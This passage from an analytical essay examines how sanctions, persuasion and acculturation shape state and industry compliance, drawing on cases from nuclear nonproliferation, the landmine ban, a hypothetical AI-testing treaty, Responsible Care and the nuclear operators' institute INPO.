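This conflicts with Rublee less than it appears to. If Japan joined because Washington asked, it may have done so because it feared for its alliance or because it saw the United States as a model, which Rublee calls identification. Joining the treaty is also a separate decision from forgoing the bomb, as Libya's secret nuclear purchases showed.

### Miller on programmes that never start

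Sanctions might also explain nuclear restraint, although their record looks poor. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions does deter governments from starting one. That threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed sanctions laws and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. Governments that depended on the United States for trade and protection could see what they would lose. Those that started programmes anyway had little to lose, so sanctions fell on the states least likely to give in.

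An example shows when material pressure leads governments to comply. Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to each of two governments, and *p* is the chance that the United States detects a weapons programme and punishes it.

| | Loss if sanctioned | Expected loss at *p* = 0.1 | Expected loss at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent state | 300 | 30, so it starts | 150, so it does not start |
| Isolated state | 50 | 5, so it starts | 25, so it starts |

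When the isolated state's programme is discovered, the state loses the full 50 but continues, because the bomb is still worth more to it than that. A count of imposed sanctions would include this case, in which sanctions failed, but not the dependent state, which never started a programme and so was never sanctioned.

Miller tested the argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both relied on American protection and had weapons programmes in the 1970s. States started nuclear programmes less often after the threat of sanctions became credible, and the states that still started them had insulated, inward-looking regimes. This second finding is better evidence than the falling rate, which could have many causes. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject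 largely accepted that sanctions had limited proliferation.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with civilian nuclear energy were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, even though they have more of the necessary skills. Nuclear energy attracts monitoring, which raises *p*, and gives other governments something more to cut off, which raises the loss.

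The main weakness, which Miller partly acknowledges, is that states that depend heavily on the United States are also likely to be more sensitive to the norms it sponsors. An isolated regime has little trade to lose and few friendly states whose opinion it values, so Miller's theory and Rublee's both predict that it will be the one to build a bomb. The timing somewhat favours Miller's theory, because the NPT had been in force for most of a decade before the American laws were passed. But NPT membership was still growing in those years, so the norm and the threat grew stronger at the same time.

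Sanctions deter only if a government can avoid them by complying. Suppose the dependent state would suffer 200 of its loss of 300 anyway because of unrelated disputes with Washington. Only 100 then depends on its nuclear policy, so the expected loss at *p* = 0.5 falls to 50 and the state starts a programme. In advice published by CNAS in 2019, Miller recommended giving prompt and meaningful relief to states that strike a bargain, and prioritising nuclear weapons over other disputes, even if that meant lifting some non-nuclear sanctions.

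### China in security institutions, 1980 to 2000

China is harder to explain in material terms, because it accepted limits on its own weapons while it was becoming more powerful. To find out why, Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore. Each of the three processes in Johnston's typology explains a different part of China's record.

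Mimicking explains China's early years in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva that it joined in 1980. Its diplomats copied the way other delegations prepared working papers, and replaced speech-making with technical argument. As the talks became faster and more complicated, China needed people who could follow them. A small group of specialists in the foreign ministry grew until it led the work of coordinating policy between ministries, in competition with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. By then, without anyone needing to change their mind about disarmament, many officials had a professional interest in China's continued participation.

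Johnston attributes two later decisions to concern for China's image. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Non-Western governments had condemned it for continuing to test from 1993 to 1996, while negotiations were under way. China also accepted a revised protocol on landmines that year, which set manufacturing standards meant to make mines less dangerous to civilians. Both agreements went against the army's interests, since it wanted to complete its nuclear programme and earned money from selling mines. Chinese diplomats sought compromises that would spare the country further blame and preserve its image as a "responsible" great power.

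Johnston also tested a material explanation by asking whether China had made these concessions to gain power, including through better relations with the United States. If China had been trying to please Washington, it would probably have avoided provoking it elsewhere, but it fired missiles towards Taiwan in the same period. The French political scientist David Ambrosetti, reviewing the book in 2010, found this test unconvincing. Another part of the government could have fired the missiles on its own initiative, or they could have been meant for an audience at home, so the launches are weak evidence of why diplomats wanted a test ban. Ambrosetti also doubted that reputation and material power can be separated. Officials who are respected abroad may get resources more easily at home, and powerful states can use their influence over others to create what looks like general disapproval.

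A sceptic could also point to the timing of the signature. China signed in September, two months after the last test in its series, so it had already collected much of the data that testing could provide. It did not ratify the treaty in the years Johnston studied. Even so, the agreement restricted future tests that the army wanted to keep possible, and it is hard to see what China gained militarily.

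Johnston attributes China's participation in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue organized by Southeast Asian states, to persuasion. The forum was based on the idea that states can make one another safer by consulting, and Johnston argues that Chinese officials came to believe this was possible in their region. The evidence comes partly from official speeches and media coverage, which a government can adjust without changing its beliefs. Ambrosetti thinks Johnston does not rule out the simpler explanation that China wanted a counterweight to American pressure. The forum also did not require members to give up any weapons, so the strongest evidence for persuasion comes from the case that required the smallest military sacrifice.

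Foot, another reviewer, points out that the book is about individuals and groups inside institutions rather than whole states. On that reading, China's policy changed partly because officials who cared about foreign opinion gained influence over those who did not, and it could change back if they lost that influence.

### The landmine ban

China accepted the landmine protocol in 1996 but refused to sign the complete ban that most states negotiated the next year. Campaigners had turned to a ban because the protocol's rules were weak. The protocol talks required every state's agreement, so the heaviest users of mines could block anything stricter.

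The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, relied mainly on framing. Armies had thought of mines as ordinary defensive equipment. The campaign presented them as a humanitarian problem, since a civilian can set off a mine as easily as a soldier can, and mines stay in the ground after a war ends. Governments already accepted that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so they could support the ban without adopting a new principle.

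Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in October 1996 by inviting them back to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Small and middle powers worked with the campaigners outside the United Nations disarmament bodies, where a single state could have blocked the treaty. The treaty gained 122 signatories in December 1997 and came into force in March 1999. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten, and the treaty allows no reservations.

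Since then, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. This is a change in practice, since armies gave up weapons they already owned. It is less clear how much those armies wanted the mines, because states that expected to need them had the most reason to stay out of the treaty.

Three of the five permanent members of the Security Council, China, Russia and the United States, never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Britain and France did, so great-power status alone does not explain refusal. Johnston attributes China's refusal to the criticism itself, which was fragile and had little effect on Chinese officials. Ambrosetti thinks the case shows the weakness of a campaign that leaves the usual intergovernmental channels and relies on loud moral demands from outside. But a complete ban also required more of the army than a manufacturing standard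 did. The forum and the demands on the army both changed between 1996 and 1997, so we can't say which of them made China refuse.

The norm influenced one major power that stayed out of the treaty, the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes how the United States argued that it still needed mines in Korea, but for years produced no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also led the world in paying for mine clearance. This restraint was fairly easy for a country with plenty of other weapons, and it weakened when circumstances changed. The Biden administration announced in late 2024 that it would give banned mines to Ukraine. In December 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive that removed the geographic limits on American use and let commanders decide when to use mines.

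### Russia's neighbours leave

The five countries that have left the landmine treaty all lie near Russia. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, while Finland and Poland did not join until 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). The Baltic states joined around the time they entered NATO and the European Union, when they had most reason to show that they belonged among western European states. That fits acculturation, but Russia also seemed less threatening then, so giving up mines would have looked less risky.

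After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, these governments began to reconsider. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty. JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) quotes them as wanting to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that on 17 June a Cambodian landmine survivor handed the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. The first formal notices of withdrawal followed ten days later. The Baltic states' membership ended in December, and Finland's and Poland's ended early in 2026.

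Status pressure failed here, but the other members applied little of it. Abramson reports that some delegations at the members' December 2025 meeting acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. In the final report, the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. If Terman is right that criticism from friends is the hardest to dismiss, the western European allies were the critics who mattered, and a mild rebuke from them would have done little to change the minds of the Polish or Finnish governments.

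Leaving together probably also made withdrawal easier. Suppose a government values mines at 5 and the standing it would lose by leaving the treaty at 20, so it stays. If the threat of invasion raises the value of mines to 15, it still stays. But if four neighbours leave too and share the blame, the loss of standing might fall to 10, and the government leaves. If it valued mines at 40, it would leave whatever the others did. The process that drives a norm cascade can therefore run in reverse among a small group of states that take cues from one another.

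Norway has stayed in the landmine treaty although it also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, so a border with Russia does not by itself explain why other states left. Norway's border is short, and its generals may have less use for mines. But Norway was also an early champion of the ban and hosted the conference that agreed the text, which makes conviction or identification plausible. Lebanon, which has had recent wars on its own territory, joined while the others were leaving. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 162.

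The withdrawals show that the five governments had not internalized the ban as the treaty words it, without exception for circumstances. They do not prove that the governments were insincere when they signed. The ministers did not argue that mines had become harmless to civilians, and someone convinced by the humanitarian case in 2005 could still accept it and think that the danger from Russia now outweighed it. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start making mines again, so they had given up something they later wanted back.

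Ukraine tried to remain a member of the Mine Ban Treaty without being bound by it. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not permit. It could not lawfully have withdrawn either, because a country cannot leave during an armed conflict. The other members rejected the suspension but invited Ukraine to keep working with them. Russia had been using mines widely, and monitors found that Ukraine had used them too. Ukraine's government still sought a legal basis for its actions while fighting for its territory. This is some evidence that the norm influenced it, though not enough to prevent it from using mines.

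### Approval and security

The major powers that rejected the landmine ban did join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hultman and Norris (2026), in *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm*, note that no state has formally withdrawn from it or from the convention on biological weapons. A state with nuclear weapons and a modern air force probably loses little by giving up poison gas, so concern for its standing can more easily lead it to join.

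A state can, however, join a treaty and still violate it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over a declared stockpile, but international inspectors later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. The threat led Syria to join the convention and give up weapons, but not to comply fully. The Syrian government was fighting for survival and was already a pariah to many of the states that condemned it, so it had little to lose from further disapproval.

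Hultman and Norris cite research suggesting that norms decay when states challenge them and go unpunished. The landmine ban depends mostly on disapproval, whereas the nuclear norm has been backed by sanctions and by promises of military protection, which make a national bomb less necessary. Hultman and Norris also summarize research finding that such promises substantially reduce the chance that a state will seek nuclear weapons. This support has probably made the nuclear norm more durable, but it also means that decades of restraint are weak evidence of what status pressure could have achieved alone.

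European governments have become less sure of American protection, and their nuclear restraint is under more strain. Germany's chancellor has discussed a nuclear umbrella shared with France, Sweden's prime minister has held talks with France and Britain, and Finland has announced plans to end its ban on hosting nuclear weapons. Most of this is compatible with the NPT. Only the Polish prime minister's hint that Poland might seek its own weapons pointed towards a direct violation. So far these governments have mostly looked for protection that does not require breaking the treaty, as one would expect if they still cared about their international standing but had to weigh it against fears for their security.

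Rublee warned that states might rethink their choices if the social supports for nuclear restraint weakened. Germany and Sweden were two of the five cases in Rublee's book. If they lose confidence in their allies' protection and still decide against nuclear weapons, that will be better evidence of persuasion than anything they did while the protection seemed secure.

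## Designing membership, rules and monitoring for each mechanism

Campaigners for the landmine ban accepted that some of the heaviest users of mines would stay out in order to get an absolute rule, whereas the negotiators of the earlier protocol kept those states in with weaker rules. Goodman and Jinks devoted much of their 2004 article to such choices. They asked whether states should have to meet conditions to join a human rights treaty, how precise its obligations should be, and how to enforce them. The three mechanisms imply conflicting answers, and Goodman and Jinks argued that those implied by acculturation go against conventional wisdom in human rights scholarship. The table shows which design choices follow from each mechanism.

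| Choice | Material pressure | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | States that have already met set conditions | Doubters as well as supporters, in small groups | Nearly every state, as long as most members respect the norm |
| How precise the duties are | Exact, so that a violation is easy to prove | A principle, with room to argue about how it applies | Simple and visible at first, stricter later |
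| How to monitor and enforce | Inspections tied to rewards and penalties | Confidential review among experts | Public comparison with peers |

The three mechanisms conflict most over membership. When coercion uses membership as the reward, the existing members should withhold it until a state has reformed. The Council of Europe lost this leverage over Romania by admitting it too early. Persuasion and acculturation both favour letting the state in, because officials on the outside hear fewer of the arguments and have less contact with the group. Goodman and Jinks expect a state to be more likely to conform when its reference group is large and important to it, and when it has more exposure to that group. Size helps acculturation because a hundred members can make a holdout look isolated, but that is too many for the serious discussion that persuasion requires.

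Coercion requires exactly worded rules, because officials must show that someone broke a rule before they can impose a penalty. Persuasion requires a text that leaves some questions open for experts to debate. A simple duty is enough for acculturation, which requires only that other governments can easily see who conforms.

A simple duty also makes it easy to conform on paper. Goodman and Jinks answer that ratifying a treaty earns a state some credit at first, but other states gradually notice that ratification changes little. A government then has to pass new laws to earn the same credit, and eventually only a good record earns it. This process depends on other governments looking closely, which Hathaway thought they seldom do.

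Publicly comparing members' compliance can weaken a norm. If a report shows that 60 of a treaty's 80 members are violating it, a government that wants to be like its peers has a reason to violate it too.

Goodman and Jinks thought coercion and persuasion might change behaviour faster than acculturation under some conditions, but would have difficulty sustaining the change without some acculturation. They did not claim that acculturation was the most effective mechanism. If coercion and persuasion do need acculturation to sustain change, most treaties will need features from more than one column of the table, and the conflicts between the columns matter in practice.

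### Poor performers as members

The case for open membership assumes that members with good practices will improve those with bad ones. In *Norm Transmission in International Organizations*, Greenhill (2012) reports strong convergence in human rights practices among states that belong to the same international organizations. The effect remained after excluding the organizations most concerned with human rights. According to The Journalist's Resource, the underlying study covered abuses in 137 countries between 1982 and 2000. States that join the same organizations may already have been growing more alike for other reasons, but the finding is consistent with acculturation.

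Convergence can also make good members worse. Suppose ten states each score 8 out of 10 for respecting rights and admit an eleventh that scores 2, which lowers the average to about 7.45. If every member moves a tenth of the way towards the average in a year, the newcomer rises to 2.55 and each of the others falls to 7.95. The newcomer's gain equals the others' combined loss. If the ten states admit ten such newcomers at once, each newcomer rises only to 2.3 and each original member falls to 7.7.

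Open membership therefore improves performance overall only if members move towards the best performers instead of the average. Whether they do is one of the questions Goodman and Jinks wanted researchers to test. The example also suggests admitting poor performers a few at a time.

Members can do more damage by changing what the group stands for. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2022), in *The Authoritarian Trojan Horse Threatening Liberal International Organizations*, found that backsliding states, whose democratic institutions are weakening, were more likely than others to vote against United Nations Human Rights Council resolutions targeting particular countries between 2006 and 2021. Inboden (2023), in *Defending the Global Human Rights System From Authoritarian Assault*, describes repressive governments working to undermine the mechanisms meant to hold them accountable.

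This is good evidence of dilution, but it doesn't show that stricter entry rules would have prevented it. Meyerrose and Nooruddin point out in *Trojan Horses in Liberal International Organizations* that the backsliders joined prominent Western institutions before they began backsliding. They would have passed an entry test. The power to suspend a member would be more useful if the violator's allies could not block it. In the European Union, Hungary and Poland could block each other's suspension.

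Entry tests do not always measure performance. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club* describes how vague membership criteria let an organization's founders admit their allies while delaying rivals or demanding larger concessions from them. A government that fails such a test because of its alliances has little reason to reform.

Some organizations that began as small clubs have since broadened their membership. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) traced the development of regulatory networks, through which national regulators cooperate, and interviewed a dozen negotiators and staff members. Many of the networks had admitted dissenting countries and set up or expanded independent secretariats. These changes complement each other because, if permanent staff do the monitoring, a poor performer can belong to the group and be influenced by it without controlling the reports about itself. But its government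 may still vote on the secretariat's budget.

### Vague, general and exact rules

Negotiators often soften the duties that states will find hardest to carry out. When states ignore those duties, the cause could be the soft wording or the difficulty of the task. Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram, writing in Good Authority, describe an unusual case that helps separate the two causes. In 1991 a handful of practitioners took a couple of days to draft the Paris Principles, a set of standards for national human rights institutions. Governments adopted the Principles in 1993 without weakening the text, so its soft wording was not mainly a concession to reluctant states.

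Linos and Pegram compared 22 provisions across more than 100 institutions. The chance that a country would adopt a provision rose from 55 to 74 per cent when the Principles recommended it firmly, but stayed the same or fell when they recommended it weakly. The Principles said only that an institution "may" hear complaints from individuals, and a Chilean minister cited the Principles to justify an institution that could not. Some authoritarian governments gave their institutions only the powers that the text firmly required.

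This is strong evidence that optional wording invites evasion, even in a non-binding document. It is weaker evidence for exact wording, because one of the firm provisions said that institutions "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible, which is clear but not precise.

*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes vague rules from general ones, which people usually lump together as imprecise. A vague rule has unclear boundaries, while a general rule covers a broad category. If a park bans horse-drawn carriages, the rule is specific and a motorist can drive in. A ban on vehicles is general, and most people would agree that it covers cars. A ban on "dangerous" vehicles is vague, because a motorist can argue that a car isn't dangerous.

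Canfil ran a writing contest for 450 lawyers and advanced law students, with about $25,000 in prizes, to test the effect of treaty wording. Participants read an imaginary treaty that limited the number of certain satellites and advised a client on whether it restricted a new one. Canfil randomly varied the treaty's wording, whether the satellite was familiar or had a novel kind of orbit, and whether the client was a neutral registration authority or the government that had invented the satellite and wanted to launch it.

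Under the specific treaty, participants readily restricted the familiar satellite but were reluctant to restrict the novel one. Under the more general treaty, they tended to restrict both. The estimated effect of combining specific wording with a novel satellite was −4.8 points on a seven-point scale. Working for the government did not significantly change participants' conclusions, although those who recommended restraint to the government wrote more about its credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text.

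The general version of the treaty also contained two vague provisions. Canfil included them to make the test harder, but they prevent the experiment from isolating the effect of vagueness. The experiment also measures legal advice, which a government may ignore.

Canfil supports the experiment with two treaties on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and bans poisonous gases and "all analogous" materials. In the 1960s the United States used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam. Other governments thought the protocol covered these gases, and American officials found only Australia and Portugal willing to say openly that it did not. President Ford eventually renounced most uses of tear gas in war, and the United States joined the protocol.

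The Chemical Weapons Convention is about 200 pages long and lists banned substances by their chemical structure. Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed secretly, was not on the list when attackers used it against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Members took about two years to add it. But the convention also bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, listed or not, so Canfil overstates the gap in concluding that members couldn't accuse Russia of breaking the convention in the meantime. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The case is therefore a better argument for combining a general ban with a detailed list than for choosing between them. The general ban prevents an inventor from claiming that a new weapon is legal, and the list gives inspectors something definite to look for.

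### Public monitoring and private discussion

Checkel found that persuasion works best in private, while acculturation needs an audience. Meyerrose and Nooruddin studied the Universal Periodic Review, which is public, and found that backsliding states were more critical when they reviewed advanced Western democracies. These states also emphasized issues that suited their interests and played down those that might threaten a government's control over its citizens. A delegate who uses the review for political advantage is unlikely to be persuaded by it.

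Organizers can keep the two apart to some extent by holding expert discussions behind closed doors and publishing only the conclusions. The nationality committee in Strasbourg worked roughly this way. Keeping them apart is harder when the subject is a country's own failures, because an official who expects a public report has a reason to conceal problems from the experts too. Monitors could give a government a fixed period, say six months, to admit and correct a fault before they publish anything.

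The delay has a cost, because domestic groups that want reform cannot use findings they have not seen.

### A treaty on testing AI models, written three ways

Suppose governments negotiate a treaty that requires them to have dangerous AI models tested before release. This example illustrates the reasoning and is not evidence that any version of the treaty would work.

A drafter who relied on material pressure might write: "No party shall permit the release of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until an accredited laboratory has completed the tests in Annex A." A state could join only after inspectors had approved its laboratory. Companies could then sell models certified by that laboratory in every member's market, and members would bar uncertified models.

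For persuasion, the text might read, "Each party shall test models that could cause grave harm and explain its methods to the other parties' experts." The experts would meet in small, closed working groups, and states that had not joined could send their own.

For acculturation, the rule might be "Each party shall have every dangerous model tested before release and publish the result within thirty days." Any state could join, and an annual report would compare the parties.

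| Problem | Material pressure | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major power stays out | Members keep its uncertified models off their markets | Members invite its experts to the working groups | Members publicize how few states remain outside |
| A party tests badly | Members stop accepting its certificates | Foreign experts repeat the tests alongside its staff | The annual report sets its methods beside those of its peers |
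| A party hides results | Inspectors investigate, and members suspend its market access | Experts question it in private | Members condemn it publicly, if they find out |

Closing markets to a major power works only if its companies need those markets and the members keep them closed. Suppose joining would cost the power 100 and losing the members' markets would cost it 150, so it joins. If half of that trade continues anyway because the members' own businesses want its models, staying out costs it only 75, so it does not join. Publicity might work on a government that wants the members' respect, but a major power may have followers who stay out with it. The working groups might convince its scientists but not its ministers.

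The power might also join the first version because its wording leaves a loophole. Canfil suggests that states confident of keeping a technological lead may prefer rules that new technology can escape. If the power's companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models would fall below the threshold and need no test. The other two versions rely on the vague terms "dangerous" and "grave harm", so a party could decide that none of its models qualified. The drafters could reduce both problems by requiring tests for all general-purpose models except those listed in an annex, which the members could update quickly.

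A party may test badly because it lacks skilled people. Losing recognition for its certificates would give it a reason to improve but would not teach it how, so the persuasion version is probably the most useful in that case. Under the acculturation version, it might copy the outward form of a respected laboratory without the expertise, much as the Congo did with its national research council.

Hidden test results are the hardest problem, because a treaty can discourage governments from reporting honestly. Suppose a government would lose 40 units if it reported a failed test, because the model's release would be delayed, and 200 in total if it were caught hiding the failure. It does better by hiding the failure unless the chance of discovery is at least one in five. If members also impose a penalty of 60 for the failure itself, the government loses 100 by reporting it, and the chance of discovery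 has to be at least one in two. Members should therefore penalize concealment and not failed tests.

Publishing test results has a similar effect, since a bad result embarrasses the government. Members could limit this by ranking parties on whether they test and publish, not on their models' scores. Honesty is easiest in the persuasion version, because a party can admit a failure in confidence. But if a government hides a failure anyway, the working group can do little more than ask awkward questions.

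## Industry codes and the behaviour of firms

An industry code is a set of standards, usually stricter than the law, that a trade association or other private body writes and firms agree to follow. Codes are in one respect easier to study than treaties, because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases every year, whether or not their owners have signed a code. Researchers can therefore compare the conduct of firms that signed with that of firms that did not.

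### Why firms sign

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare a shared reputation like this to a fishery, which any one boat can damage for the rest. They cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

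Firms also sign industry codes to avoid regulation. Jennifer Nash points out that a firm can enjoy much of what a trade association achieves, such as successful lobbying, without joining, so an association that burdens its members risks losing them. Associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Customers and investors give firms another reason to sign, since some fund managers favour firms that have adopted a code. Some company managers are convinced that the code is right, and King and Lenox allow that others may copy firms that have already joined. Persuasion, acculturation and coercion can therefore each lead a firm to sign.

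It is harder to explain why a firm would then do what it promised. Suppose cleaning up costs a firm 5 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 20, which the firms share in proportion to sales. A firm with 30 per cent of sales gets 6, so it gains by cleaning up even if no other firm does. A firm with 10 per cent gets only 2, so it would rather leave the work to others.

Now suppose the code comes with a label worth 8 to each member, because customers and regulators trust it. The smaller firm gains 5 if it signs and cleans up (8 + 2 − 5), but 8 if it signs and does nothing. If *q* is the chance that the association catches and expels a firm that does nothing, cleaning up is the better choice only when

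8(1 − *q*) ≤ 5

so *q* must be at least three in eight. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this problem, which economists call moral hazard, together with adverse selection, the tendency of a code to attract the wrong members. A label is worth most to the firms with the worst records, because campaigners and regulators are most likely to pursue them.

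### Responsible Care

The chemical industry responded to the Bhopal disaster with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes list more than 100 management practices. One requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each firm decides how much. Firms assessed their own progress every year and submitted a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but never did, partly because competition law restricts how far rival firms may punish one another.

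King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They scored each plant by how far its emissions exceeded the level expected for its size and line of business.

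The firms that joined were larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known, as one would expect if they had more reputation to protect. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which names they recognized. The firms that joined were also dirtier than others in the same line of business, which is consistent with adverse selection.

Members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 a year, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. In a separate comparison of total emissions before and after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in these years, so a trade association could have pointed to a large improvement that its code had done little to produce.

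Members differed from other firms before they joined, which could explain their slower progress, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. Members still did no better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is a weak test because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They reasonably conclude that the programme did not speed up improvement, and are cautious about saying that it slowed improvement.

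Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a firm's decision to join Responsible Care but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey would give Dow more reason to join, making all its plants members, but should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. They also used a second factor, whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

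On this evidence, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of progress. The method fails if a firm that learns to clean up one plant uses the same technique at its others. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, and its plausible range ran from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. None of these analyses supports the claim that the code reduced pollution substantially, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is less secure.

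The code did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents. The larger figure depends on the assumption that regulators' pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading firms to join. That is doubtful, because a firm under scrutiny for its emissions may become more careful in general. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

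Firms had their own reasons to carry out the safety codes, because an explosion wrecks a firm's own plant and makes the news, while a year's emissions appear in a public register that few people read. The programme's workshops could show firms how to carry out these codes. As when states decouple treaty commitments from practice, firms improved the conduct that outsiders noticed more than their less noticeable conduct. Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did less harm to the rest of the industry after Responsible Care began. King and Lenox had warned that an association trying to protect a reputation can work on public perception instead of reducing pollution.

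### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the programme was losing its purpose. The law covered 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, and some companies were distancing themselves from it. The association announced that independent auditors would certify every member. Certification started in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

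Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, and found no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no detectable effect.

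The most likely reason is that, according to Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft, the auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them, but certification required no particular level of emissions. In the example above, a firm with good paperwork and unchanged emissions would still face a *q* close to zero. Members had probably already made the easier safety improvements, which may also help explain the accident result.

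The American Chemistry Council now has nearly 1,200 plants under outside audit. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members over the same years, nobody can tell how much of the cut is due to Responsible Care.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry set up a much more demanding system. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said that each company licensed to run a reactor had become "a hostage" of every other. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book named after this remark, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute a surprising success.

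In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The commission reported that INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about twenty. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks on site and another three or four weeks preparing and reviewing their findings. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

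This part of the system works mainly by persuasion. The visitors run reactors themselves and discuss problems with their hosts in private, so the visits meet several of Checkel's conditions for persuasion. The visitors also take ideas back to their own plants, where engineers may adopt a practice because a well-regarded plant uses it, which is closer to acculturation.

INPO rates each nuclear site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and reads out every site's rating. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants rated 1. One former head of a utility's nuclear operations likened a top rating to winning an Academy Award. This is acculturation, and it can work without publicity if the executives know one another and care what the others think.

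Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to cooperate with INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, can see INPO's ratings and charges better-rated sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) sets out the steps for dealing with a member that does not respond. INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive, then its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership, though INPO had never needed to do so.

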